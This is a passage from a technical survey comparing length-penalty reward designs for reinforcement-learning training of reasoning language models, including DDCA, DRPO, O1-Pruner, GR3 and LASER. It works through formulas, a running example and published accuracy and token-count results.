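DDCA and the linear penalty reached similar average lengths, but DDCA was about 4 points more accurate on both models. The largest difference was on GSM8K, where the linear penalty cut responses to a few hundred tokens and lost 9 to 10 points relative to RLOO. The √3 problem should have its largest effect there, since a model trained with GRPO gets the same strong incentive to be brief on every problem it always solves. But DDCA also differs from this baseline in the shape of its penalty and in its scaling by solve rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much the division contributed.

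The TLMRE baseline came closer to DDCA. On DeepScaleR it averaged 71.0% with 3,431 tokens, slightly worse than DDCA on both measures. On the other model it hardly shortened responses. The letters TLMRE are the initials of Arora and Zanette's title, although Peng and colleagues attribute the method to another paper.

An ablation on R1-Distill-1.5B removed one part of DDCA at a time:

| Version | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
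|---|---|---|---|---|
| full DDCA | 86.2 | 3,248 | 26.5 | 9,616 |
| no scaling by solve rate | 86.3 | 3,044 | 21.9 | 8,992 |
| no separate length baseline | 86.5 | 3,973 | 25.4 | 11,111 |

Scaling by solve rate seems to have protected accuracy on AIME, though 4.6 points is only about 1.4 of its 30 problems. The separate baseline made responses shorter and hardly changed accuracy. The dilution argument predicts the opposite effect on length, since a version that penalised correct responses too heavily should have produced shorter ones. In discussing this result, Peng and colleagues instead say that dilution weakens the pressure to be brief. The rearranged formula suggests another explanation. Dilution weakens the push against wrong answers, which tend to be long, so removing dilution could shorten responses indirectly.

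The AIME scores need some caution because they vary between experiments. In a separate test of three penalty weights, accuracy fell from 24.9% with the smallest weight to 23.1% with the largest, and all three scores were below the 26.5% in the main results. DDCA's 1.5-point lead over RLOO on AIME is smaller than the gap between the two experiments.

### DRPO: a positive weight for every correct answer

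*DRPO* (Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization) is motivated by the problem that a length penalty can give a correct response a negative advantage. Its main example applies Arora and Zanette's reward to three correct and three wrong answers, and the longest correct answer gets an advantage of −0.17 under GRPO. The example's numbers imply a penalty weight of 1, which Arora and Zanette's method doesn't allow, and in that group the advantage turns negative only when the weight is above about 0.9. A second example uses a weight of 0.4 on ten responses, eight of them correct, and the longest correct response gets an advantage of −0.02. The problem is more serious for some other rewards, such as HAPO's, which gives negative advantages to six of the same eight correct responses.

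Some methods avoid this by choosing the weight carefully. *SmartThinker* sets it so that no correct response goes negative, and Li and colleagues require only that a correct response of average length does not. *DRPO* instead drops the group advantage altogether. It raises the likelihood of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones, concentrating on the wrong responses the model is most likely to give. Length affects only how much each correct response counts:

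weight of a correct response = exp(s/λ) / (mean of exp(s/λ) over the correct responses)

Here s is 1 − length / maximum length, and λ sets how strongly the method favours short responses, with smaller values favouring them more. The formula is the exact solution to a trade-off. Among all ways of redistributing probability over the correct responses, it gives the highest average s after subtracting λ times the distance from the current model's own distribution. (The distance measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

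With a maximum of 10,000 tokens, the correct responses in the running example get these weights:

| Response | Tokens | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2,000 | 1.40 | 1.95 | 2.65 |
| C | 3,000 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| D | 4,000 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| E | 7,000 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Every weight is positive, but at the strongest setting E's weight is almost zero. A positive weight doesn't guarantee that a response becomes more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. In a group with no wrong answers, weighting B much more heavily than E can reduce E's probability, just as a negative advantage would.

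The method's weights always average 1, however long the responses are, so the length term cannot weaken the total push towards correct answers as it does under dilution. *DRPO* and DDCA fix the same fault in different ways.

*DRPO* reports that the 1.5B model's responses on GSM8K became 77% shorter with a 1.1% loss of accuracy. Harder problems lost more accuracy. One likely reason is that s measures length against a fixed maximum, not against the other responses. With the 8,000-token limit used in training and λ at 0.1, a correct response of 1,500 tokens counts 6.5 times as much as one of 3,000. If both lengths double on a harder problem, to 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, the shorter response counts 43 times as much. *DRPO* suggests using a larger λ for harder questions but leaves that to future work. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that accuracy still peaks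 at an intermediate length under DRPO.

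## O1-Pruner and Group Relative Reward Rescaling: ratios to an average length

Min–max normalisation and z-scores magnify trivial differences when the lengths in a group are close together. Dividing each length by an average avoids this, because answers of 4,000 and 4,010 tokens always get nearly the same ratio. O1-Pruner uses the average length of answers from a frozen copy of the model and adds the length term to the correctness reward. Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3) uses the average length in the current group and multiplies the reward by a factor based on length.

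### A reward measured against a frozen model

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *O1-Pruner*, describe a method they first released in January 2025, the same month as the Kimi report. Before training, they sample several responses to each problem from the original model, which they call the reference, and record the mean length and the share that are correct. These two numbers stay fixed. The reward is

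reward = (reference mean length / length) − 1 + λ × (correctness − reference accuracy)

Here λ weights correctness, so a larger λ makes length matter less, unlike a larger weight on a length penalty. The length term is 0 for a response of average length, 1 for a response half as long, and −0.5 for one twice as long.

If the running example came from the reference model, the mean length would be 4,333 tokens and the accuracy 0.67. With λ at 2, the value Luo and colleagues preferred, the rewards are:

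| Response | Tokens | Answer | Length term | Correctness term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | wrong | 3.33 | −1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 2,000 | correct | 1.17 | 0.67 | 1.83 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| D | 4,000 | correct | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| E | 7,000 | correct | −0.38 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| F | 9,000 | wrong | −0.52 | −1.33 | −1.85 |

The short wrong answer A gets the highest reward in the group. This happens because the length term divides by the answer's length, so it can never fall below −1 but has no upper limit. At this setting, any wrong answer shorter than a third of the reference mean gets a higher reward than a correct answer of average length. Raising λ to 5, the largest value in the experiments, would put all four correct responses ahead of A.

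### What a fixed standard changes

Halving every length leaves Arora and Zanette's rewards unchanged, but with a frozen standard it raises every reward, so the model is rewarded for giving shorter responses overall. It also widens the differences between the responses' length terms, so the pressure to be brief increases as responses get shorter. In the running example, the length terms of B and E differ by 1.55. If all the lengths halved and the standard stayed at 4,333 tokens, they would differ by 3.10, while a correct answer would still be worth only 2 points more than a wrong one.

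O1-Pruner avoids this problem because it also keeps the responses fixed. It trains on responses sampled from the reference model, so the lengths it scores never shrink. This probably explains why the method works even with λ set to 0, when the reward depends on length alone. In that setting, the average accuracy of Marco-o1-7B, a small reasoning model, still rose slightly. Su and colleagues also trained on the original model's responses, and their training was stable, whereas Yi and colleagues did not, and their runs collapsed.

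Freezing the responses also limits what the model can learn, because it never trains on the shorter responses it has become able to write. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own correct responses under a token limit, and they attribute most of the benefit to drawing those responses from the current model.

Later projects that adapted O1-Pruner to fresh samples put limits on the reward. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) keeps the frozen statistics for each prompt but clips the reward to between −4 and 2. Prompts without stored statistics get only the correctness reward, which is a practical drawback of freezing the statistics.

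Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, replaced the frozen average with the group's own and limited the length term to between −1 and 1. To see what this reward favours, they calculated advantages for six kinds of answer to 200 mathematics questions, with the length term at full weight:

| Answer | Average tokens | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| correct and concise | 144 | 1.04 |
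| correct but redundant | 236 | 0.35 |
| partly correct reasoning, wrong answer | 457 | −1.28 |
| completely wrong or irrelevant | 406 | −1.19 |
| correct, no reasoning | 5 | 1.04 |
| wrong, no reasoning | 5 | 0.04 |

A wrong answer with no reasoning gets a slightly positive advantage. Without the limit, its advantage would be far larger, because the four kinds of answer with reasoning average 311 tokens and 311/5 − 1 is about 61.

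For training, Han and colleagues reduced the weight of the length term to 0.05. The results, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Model | GRPO accuracy | GRPO tokens | Accuracy with the ratio | Tokens with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.4 | 763 | 52.6 | 572 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1 | 1,031 | 67.8 | 609 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.9 | 448 | 40.6 | 393 |
| Gemma3-1B | 31.8 | 1,866 | 31.2 | 1,530 |

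Accuracy fell by about a point for three of the four models, but Phi-3.5-mini lost 5.3 points while using 12% fewer tokens. The missing correctness gate may not be the cause, since Arora and Zanette's reward has one and also lowered that model's accuracy, to 40.8%.

### O1-Pruner's results

Luo and colleagues trained Marco-o1-7B and QwQ-32B-Preview on 5,000 problems from MATH, with 16 stored responses per problem for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. They tested both on MATH, GSM8K and mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam. Marco-o1-7B's responses became 40.5% shorter, and its average accuracy rose from about 73% to 76.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview's responses became 34.7% shorter, and its average accuracy rose from about 88% to 89.3%.

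Varying λ on Marco-o1-7B gave:

| λ | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.8 | 527 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 532 |
| 2 | 76.8 | 554 |
| 5 | 76.3 | 656 |

Going from 0 to 2 raised accuracy by 2 points and lengthened responses by only 27 tokens. Going to 5 lengthened them further without improving accuracy. Luo and colleagues also split the training problems into three levels of difficulty. Training on the hardest problems produced longer responses and higher accuracy, while training on the easiest ones shortened responses without improving accuracy.

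Marco-o1-7B averaged only about 930 tokens per response before training. Two other projects tested O1-Pruner on the distillations of DeepSeek-R1, which write much longer responses. In Zhao and colleagues' test on five benchmarks, the 1.5B model's average length fell from 10,178 tokens to 4,787 and its accuracy from 59.0% to 57.2%. Most of that loss came from AIME 2025, where accuracy dropped by 8 points. The 7B model's responses shortened by only 13%, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%.

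*Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* found that O1-Pruner shortened the two models' responses more evenly, by 36% for the 1.5B model and 34% for the 7B. Relative to the original scores, accuracy rose by 0.9% for the smaller model and fell by 2.8% for the larger. Accuracy losses were modest at worst in both tests, but their results differ considerably on how much O1-Pruner shortens the 7B model's responses.

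### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, released GR3 in March 2026. It multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls as a response gets longer:

reward = task reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / group mean length)

The penalty weight is α, and the mean includes wrong answers. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. The running example, with GRPO advantages at an illustrative weight of 0.1 and at the 0.33 that Li and colleagues used for mathematics, gives:

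| Response | Answer | Length / mean | Reward, α = 0.1 | Advantage, α = 0.1 | Reward, α = 0.33 | Advantage, α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.23 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.39 |
| B | correct | 0.46 | 0.956 | 0.80 | 0.868 | 0.95 |
| C | correct | 0.69 | 0.935 | 0.75 | 0.814 | 0.80 |
| D | correct | 0.92 | 0.915 | 0.70 | 0.767 | 0.67 |
| E | correct | 1.62 | 0.861 | 0.58 | 0.652 | 0.37 |
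| F | wrong | 2.08 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.39 |

Every correct response scores above every wrong one, as under Arora and Zanette's reward. E keeps a positive advantage up to a weight of about 1.3. The factor lowers the average reward for a correct answer, which brings wrong answers closer to the group's mean, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores most of their negative advantage. Wrong answers have an advantage of −1.39 at the larger weight, compared with −1.41 when length doesn't count.

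A very long response still distorts the scale, though less than with min–max normalisation or a z-score over the whole group. If F were 129,000 tokens long, the reward gap between B and E at a weight of 0.1 would shrink from 0.095 to 0.020, about a fifth of its size. Under the other two scales, it would shrink to about a sixteenth.

Li and colleagues scale lengths by the mean rather than the standard deviation to avoid what they call "difficulty over-adaptation". As a model becomes confident on easy problems, its responses to each one converge in length and the standard deviation approaches zero. A z-score then treats a few extra tokens as a large deviation, so training shortens easy answers too much while leaving hard ones long. The mean doesn't approach zero as lengths converge. The argument depends on lengths converging during training, because in Arora and Zanette's 7B model before training,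 lengths varied more relative to the mean on easy problems.

### Why an added length term behaves differently

Two propositions explain the choice to multiply. Let R be a response's task reward, S its length score, with higher values for shorter responses, and w the weight of an added term. The first proposition subtracts the group mean from R + w × S:

(R − mean of R) + w × (S − mean of S)

The length part of the reward has the same weight whatever the quality of the response, so a model can raise its reward as easily by shortening a bad answer as by shortening a good one. If the task rewards are all equal, the model can learn only from length. *LEAD* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. It adds that no fixed weight suits all of training, because differences in length shrink once the model has learned to be brief, while correctness remains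 informative on hard problems.

The second proposition does the same for R × S:

R × (S − mean of S) + (mean of S) × (R − mean of R) − covariance of R and S

The covariance is the same for every response in the group, so it doesn't affect their order. The important change is that R multiplies the length difference in the first part. At a weight of 0.33, halving a response of average length raises S from 0.75 to 0.86. This adds 0.096 to the response's reward if its task reward is 0.9, but only 0.021 if its task reward is 0.2.

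Li and colleagues prove that when rewards are only 1 or 0, multiplying the reward by a length factor is equivalent to adding a length term that applies only to correct answers. On problems with checkable answers, the propositions therefore give GR3 no advantage over methods that already gate the length term on correctness, such as Arora and Zanette's, and any difference must come from the shape and scale of the length factor. The propositions do distinguish GR3 from rewards without a full gate, such as the Kimi reward, which collapsed in the same project's tests.

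GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the second proposition. If every response in a group has the same low score, say 0.1, that score multiplies both the differences in reward and their standard deviation, so it cancels, and the responses get the same advantages as if they had all scored 0.9. Multiplication fully protects a group of failures only when the task reward is exactly 0, which is usual in mathematics and rare with a graded score.

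### Graded rewards

A correctness gate needs a clear line between right and wrong, which scores from a human-preference model don't provide, so a developer who wants a gate has to choose a threshold. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds when training a chat model. All of them gave lower task rewards than GRPO without length control, and responses became shorter than the original model's. They attribute this to the abrupt change at the threshold, where a tiny difference in score switches the whole length penalty on or off. Multiplication avoids this jump because the penalty grows steadily with the score.

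Other projects also multiply rewards, for similar reasons. *InftyThink+* (2026) multiplies a reward for solving the task by one for efficiency, so that efficiency is rewarded only when the answer is good. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) trains a recommendation model on a graded quality reward. It combines multiplication with a separate safeguard meant to keep short, poor responses from ranking above better ones.

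That protection matters because multiplication alone can give a worse response the higher reward. Suppose one response scores 0.80 at 1.5 times the average length and another scores 0.75 at half the average. With a weight of 0.33, their rewards become 0.535 and 0.644, which reverses their order. Li and colleagues avoid most such reversals by using a far smaller weight of 0.00133 for chat, which leaves the rewards at 0.798 and 0.749.

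Multiplication also requires rewards that are never negative. If a response with a score of −2 were half the average length, a weight of 0.33 would change its reward to −1.72. At 1.5 times the average length, the reward would be −1.34, so the longer response would get the higher reward. Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response from the reward model's score and pass the difference through a sigmoid, which gives a value between 0 and 1. They do this for stability, but without a step like this, the method would penalise short bad answers more than long ones.

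### Choosing the weight

A natural aim would be for every top-scoring response to keep a positive advantage. Li and colleagues consider this too strict, because when nearly every response in a group has the maximum reward, the group mean is close to the average of those responses, and the longest are likely to fall below it. They require less: a response with the group's highest task reward and exactly average length should not have a negative advantage. As a formula:

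highest task reward / (1 + α) ≥ mean of the rescaled rewards

They test candidate values of the weight α in a short phase at the start of training and choose the largest one that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of groups. Because they choose α only once, individual groups can still fail the condition later.

An invented group shows how the condition tightens as a problem gets easier. Half the responses have 2,000 tokens and half have 6,000, and only one of the long ones is wrong:

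| Group | Largest weight that protects an average-length correct response | Largest weight that protects every correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 correct | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| 15 of 16 correct | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| all correct | none | none |

At a weight of 0.33, training would discourage the long correct responses in both of the first two groups. The last column shows that a small enough weight avoids this even if only one answer in the group is wrong. This contradicts Li and colleagues, who argue that the problem is unavoidable in nearly all-correct groups, however small the weight. It is unavoidable only in groups where every response has the maximum reward.

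In those groups even the weaker condition fails. The curve 1/(1 + αx) flattens as x grows, so a response shorter than average gains more than one longer by the same amount loses, and the average reward is higher than the reward at the average length. The four correct responses in the running example average 4,000 tokens, which is the length of D. At a weight of 0.33, D earns 0.752 and the four average 0.761, so D's advantage is negative. The √3 problem also appears, since GRPO's division almost cancels the weight in a group like this. Li and colleagues therefore discard groups in which every response scores the maximum, as Chang and colleagues did.

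The condition probably also explains why the weight for chat is about 250 times smaller than the one for mathematics. Chat responses that easily beat the reference response all score close to 1 after the sigmoid, so their groups resemble those in which every response scores the maximum. Even a small weight can matter in these groups. If two responses beat the reference by 6 and 7 points, their scores differ by only 0.0016 after the sigmoid. At a weight of 0.00133, doubling a response's length from the average lowers its reward by about 0.0013, which is nearly as much.

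### Mathematics and code

Li and colleagues trained the 1.5B and 7B distillations of DeepSeek-R1 for 1,000 steps on DeepScaleR-Preview, the set ShorterBetter used, with 16 responses to each problem. Training allowed 16,384 tokens per response and testing allowed 32,768:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
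| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 16,531 | 23.6 | 15,799 | 83.9 | 5,399 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 39.6 | 13,054 | 31.4 | 12,985 | 85.6 | 7,138 |
| 1.5B | GR3 | 45.2 | 8,381 | 32.8 | 8,137 | 89.3 | 2,214 |
| 7B | none | 52.4 | 13,213 | 39.4 | 14,032 | 92.1 | 3,994 |
| 7B | GRPO | 57.1 | 11,079 | 44.7 | 12,540 | 92.1 | 5,006 |
| 7B | GR3 | 60.1 | 7,923 | 46.9 | 8,582 | 94.0 | 1,764 |

GR3 was more accurate than GRPO in every column and used 28% to 69% fewer tokens. The reduction was largest on MATH500, even though training discarded groups in which every answer was correct. The model must therefore have learned to write shorter answers from other problems and carried this over to MATH500.

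The size of the accuracy gain is less certain. Each AIME score averages 32 attempts per problem, which removes much of the sampling noise, but scores also vary from step to step during training. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model's lead over GRPO was 3.0 points at step 800 and 5.6 points at step 1,000, partly because GRPO's score fell between those steps.

Li and colleagues suggest that GR3 is more accurate because shorter responses concentrate the reward on the steps that matter rather than spreading it over thousands of repetitive tokens. A simpler explanation is that models trained with GRPO more often fail to finish. In one published example, a skater facing north spins 2,250 degrees to her right. Both 1.5B models work out that this is six full turns plus 90 degrees, which leaves her facing east. The GR3 model checks this once and answers. The GRPO model reaches the same result repeatedly but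 keeps rechecking it and never gives a final answer. One example can't show how common this is, and both explanations may be partly right.

A test of five weights on the 1.5B model supports the calibrated choice of 0.33:

| Weight α | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 34.9 | 6,316 | 83.0 | 848 |
| 0.50 | 40.5 | 7,923 | 87.1 | 1,705 |
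| 0.33 | 45.2 | 8,381 | 89.3 | 2,214 |
| 0.20 | 45.1 | 10,174 | 88.9 | 2,838 |
| 0.10 | 43.2 | 10,759 | 88.2 | 3,419 |

At weights below 0.33, responses got longer without becoming more accurate. Above 0.33, accuracy fell quickly, and at a weight of 1 the model scored slightly lower on MATH500 than before training.

On programming benchmarks, GR3 mainly reduced token use. The 7B model scored 41.6% on LiveCodeBench using 7,504 tokens with GR3, compared with 42.4% using 10,956 tokens with GRPO. On MultiPL-E, which tests several programming languages, it scored 70.9% using 2,127 tokens with GR3, compared with 71.1% using 4,794 with GRPO. The 1.5B model scored 24.9% on LiveCodeBench with GR3, compared with 23.4% with GRPO, and used 28% fewer tokens.

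### Training on human preferences

For chat, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with their reasoning mode switched off, using scores from a preference model. They tested them on two benchmarks in which another model judges the responses. AlpacaEval corrects its scores for length, while the version of Arena-Hard they used does not:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
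|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GRPO roughly doubled the length of responses, and on the length-corrected benchmark Qwen3-4B scored lower after GRPO training than before it. Much of that model's improvement on Arena-Hard may therefore have come from longer responses. GR3 matched or exceeded GRPO's Arena-Hard scores with responses close to the original lengths, which is harder on a benchmark that doesn't correct for length.

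These results are much better than those Weng and colleagues got with NVIDIA's added length term, where models lost a quarter to a third of the improvement from quality training. But the two projects used different benchmarks and reward models, and Weng and colleagues' models also shortened their responses well below the original length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying instead of adding.

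Under GR3, chat responses first grew longer, then shortened once the task reward levelled off. Li and colleagues intended the model to improve first and save tokens later. The sigmoid probably contributes to this pattern. Early in training, scores differ widely and the small length weight hardly matters, but as scores approach 1, the differences in quality shrink and length has more effect on each comparison.

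## How the designs compare on one example and in published tests

Six of the designs give the responses in the running example these total rewards:

| Response | Kimi | Arora and Zanette | ShorterBetter | Short-RL | O1-Pruner | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,000, wrong) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| B (2,000, correct) | 1.38 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 0.87 |
| C (3,000, correct) | 1.25 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
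| D (4,000, correct) | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| E (7,000, correct) | 0.75 | 0.83 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| F (9,000, wrong) | −0.5 | 0 | −7 | 0 | −1.85 | 0 |
| Length pressure | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1.25 | 0.91 | 1.68 | 0.28 |

The settings are the same as in the earlier sections, with a weight of 1 for the Kimi reward and Short-RL, 0.2 for Arora and Zanette's reward, and 0.33 for GR3. O1-Pruner uses this group's mean length and accuracy as its reference.

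All six designs rank the correct answers in the order B, C, D, E and put F below all of them. They differ in where they rank A, the short wrong answer. ShorterBetter ranks A above E, O1-Pruner ranks it above all four correct answers, and the other four designs rank it below all of them. A and F tie under Arora and Zanette's reward, Short-RL and GR3, but A scores higher than F under the other three.

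The last row divides B's lead over E by the average lead of correct answers over wrong ones. Subtracting a baseline or dividing by the standard deviation of rewards doesn't change this ratio, so it allows a fair comparison of designs whose rewards have different ranges. The ratio depends heavily on the settings. The Kimi reward's ratio drops to 0.12 at a weight of 0.2, close to Arora and Zanette's. Short-RL's ratio matches GR3's at 0.28 when it uses the larger correctness rewards from its mathematics projects.

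The position of A depends partly on settings too. If ShorterBetter charged 0.0005 per token instead of 0.001, A and E would tie.

### What each scale ignores

One group can't show how a scale responds when lengths change. The next table uses three groups of three correct answers and gives the difference in reward between the shortest and the longest:

| Design | 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens | 100, 500 and 900 tokens | 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens |
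|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GR3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| ShorterBetter | 8.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Short-RL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| O1-Pruner, reference mean 5,000 | 4.44 | 44.4 | 0.10 |

In every group, the min–max positions are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Both sets of values stay the same if every response gains the same number of tokens or every length is multiplied by the same factor.

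GR3 uses the ratio of each answer's length to the group's mean. This ratio stays the same when every length is multiplied by the same number, but changes when the same number of tokens is added to each. GR3 therefore treats the first two groups alike and gives almost no weight to the differences in the third. A distance in tokens changes with multiplication but not with addition. Short-RL uses a min–max scale, but its 200-token tolerance removes the differences in the third group entirely.

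When lengths are nearly equal, the longest answer may have only one more sentence than the shortest, and that sentence may be useful. Some methods add a small constant to the formula, but for a different purpose. Jiang and colleagues add 0.00001 to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, which barely changes the z-scores of two responses of 4,000 and 4,001 tokens. Adding 100 tokens instead would reduce the largest z-score in the third group from 1.22 to 0.09, but in the first group only to 1.19.

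When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can undo the protection that a ratio or a token distance gives. GR3 avoids this by discarding those groups.

### Standards that fall as the model shortens its responses

The first two columns of the table also show why pressure to be brief can continue after responses have become short. Dividing every length by ten leaves the Kimi, Arora–Zanette and GR3 rewards unchanged, because they compare each response with lengths from the current model, which fall as its responses get shorter. These rewards therefore put the same pressure on a model whose answers average 500 tokens as they did when its answers averaged 5,000.

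Suppose the standard deviation of correct responses' lengths stays at 47% of the mean, as in the running example. If each round of training lowers the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, the mean falls by 4.7% per round. After 50 rounds, it has fallen from 4,000 tokens to about 365, and the rewards look just like those in the first round.

Two things slow this decline in practice. Once short responses start to be wrong more often, the correctness reward favours longer ones, but by then accuracy has already begun to fall. If lengths converge, a standard deviation also amounts to fewer tokens, but that depends on how much the responses vary, which is weak evidence of whether their remaining steps are redundant.

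ShorterBetter's length standard also changes, but its penalty is measured in tokens, so the pressure to shorten responses weakens as their lengths converge. Short-RL's tolerance eventually removes that pressure.

A frozen standard can also give the model a point at which to stop shortening its answers, if the reward is flat below that standard. *The Halt Vector* tested such budgets offline, setting each problem's budget at the 30th percentile of its correct answers' lengths. Only about 1% of problems then lacked any signal, and shorter correct answers tended to have higher advantages (the correlation between length and advantage was −0.60). Yet training with per-problem budgets barely shortened reasoning.

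### Arora and Zanette's reward in GR3's tests

Li and colleagues compared GR3 with Arora and Zanette's reward at two weights, testing every model after 800 training steps:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
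| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The Arora–Zanette reward lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 11 and 27 points but left it almost unchanged on AIME, which is much harder. Low average length doesn't explain the loss, because a model trained in the same project with a 4,000-token limit scored 86.5% on MATH500 with an average of 1,438 tokens. The loss may instead come from how the tokens were distributed among problems, with too few going to those that needed some working.

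One published response shows what the shortened reasoning could look like. The model was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which means multiplying it by i to get −2 + 7i. It wrote one line of incorrect trigonometry and answered −2i.

Li and colleagues blame difficulty over-adaptation, the extra pressure on easy problems that comes from dividing lengths by a small standard deviation. At a weight of 0.2, adding one token to a response of average length lowers the reward by about 0.006 when the standard deviation is 8 tokens and by about 0.000015 when it is 3,266.

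That explanation is incomplete. The sigmoid limits the total penalty to the weight, so at a weight of 0.01 a correct answer can lose at most 0.01, however small the standard deviation. Accuracy still fell by 11 points, so something must have magnified the penalty.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards is the most likely cause. It cancels the weight in all-correct groups, which are common on easy problems and rare on hard ones. This would explain why the loss appeared only on MATH500 and why response lengths were similar at weights that differ by a factor of 20. The explanation is an inference, because every run in the project used the standard GRPO formula, which includes the division. Li and colleagues describe discarding all-correct groups only as part of GR3.

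Their printed reward formula takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole group, while Arora and Zanette's original takes them over correct responses only. If the code follows the printed formula, the experiment tested a variant in which the lengths of wrong answers affect the scores of correct ones.

The Kimi reward did even worse. Li and colleagues left it out of the table because training collapsed, which they attribute to adding a length term without a correctness gate. They don't report the term's weight or the training curves, but Yuan and colleagues saw the same outcome in four other projects.

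Lee and colleagues say such sudden drops in both length and accuracy are frequent when developers add length penalties to GRPO. They attribute the drops to groups whose rewards are nearly equal, which they argue give training no signal. But the signal disappears only when the rewards are exactly equal. Otherwise, dividing by their spread magnifies even slight differences, which is probably more dangerous than having no signal.

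### Why the original loss was smaller

In their first version, Arora and Zanette reported that a weight of 0.1 shortened the 7B model's responses on MATH500 by 30% and cost only 1% in accuracy. Li and colleagues' experiment differs from theirs in at least three ways that could matter:

| | Arora and Zanette | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7B | apparently 1.5B |
| Steps | 100 | 800 |
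| Responses sampled in training | 25,600 | about 1.6 million |
| Division by the standard deviation of rewards | no | yes |

The table comparing the methods doesn't name the model, but the rotation example came from a 1.5B model at step 800, according to its caption. Model size can't explain most of the difference, since Arora and Zanette's 1.5B model scored only 5 points lower on MATH500 with a penalty weight of 0.2 than with the same training and no penalty.

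Training length is harder to rule out. If the standard keeps falling, answers can shorten much more in 800 steps than in 100. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* notes that response length often rises early in reinforcement learning before it falls, so a short run may end before the full effect appears. Two other projects help separate the effect of training length from that of the division.

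### LASER: the same reward at four weights

Liu and colleagues tested Arora and Zanette's reward with GRPO while developing LASER, a method that gives a correct answer a bonus of 0.5 if it is within a target length. They did not run the Kimi reward. The results for the 1.5B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, with averages over four mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Training | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
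|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.9 | 5,042 | 28.9 | 15,956 | 56.9 | 10,177 |
| Arora and Zanette, 0.05 | 74.4 | 1,193 | 30.2 | 4,839 | 53.3 | 2,798 |
| Arora and Zanette, 0.1 | 77.0 | 1,228 | 29.0 | 6,301 | 55.1 | 3,402 |
| Arora and Zanette, 0.2 | 78.1 | 1,135 | 28.1 | 5,628 | 54.7 | 3,085 |
| Arora and Zanette, 0.4 | 74.6 | 1,069 | 25.0 | 4,747 | 53.0 | 2,629 |
| limit of 8,192 tokens | 81.8 | 1,795 | 24.8 | 4,465 | 55.3 | 2,915 |
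| LASER-D, minimum target 2,048 | 82.2 | 1,623 | 31.0 | 5,158 | 58.2 | 3,059 |

As in GR3's tests, accuracy fell on MATH500 and mostly held steady on AIME. The token limit instead lowered accuracy more on AIME (4.1 points) than on MATH500 (2.1 points).

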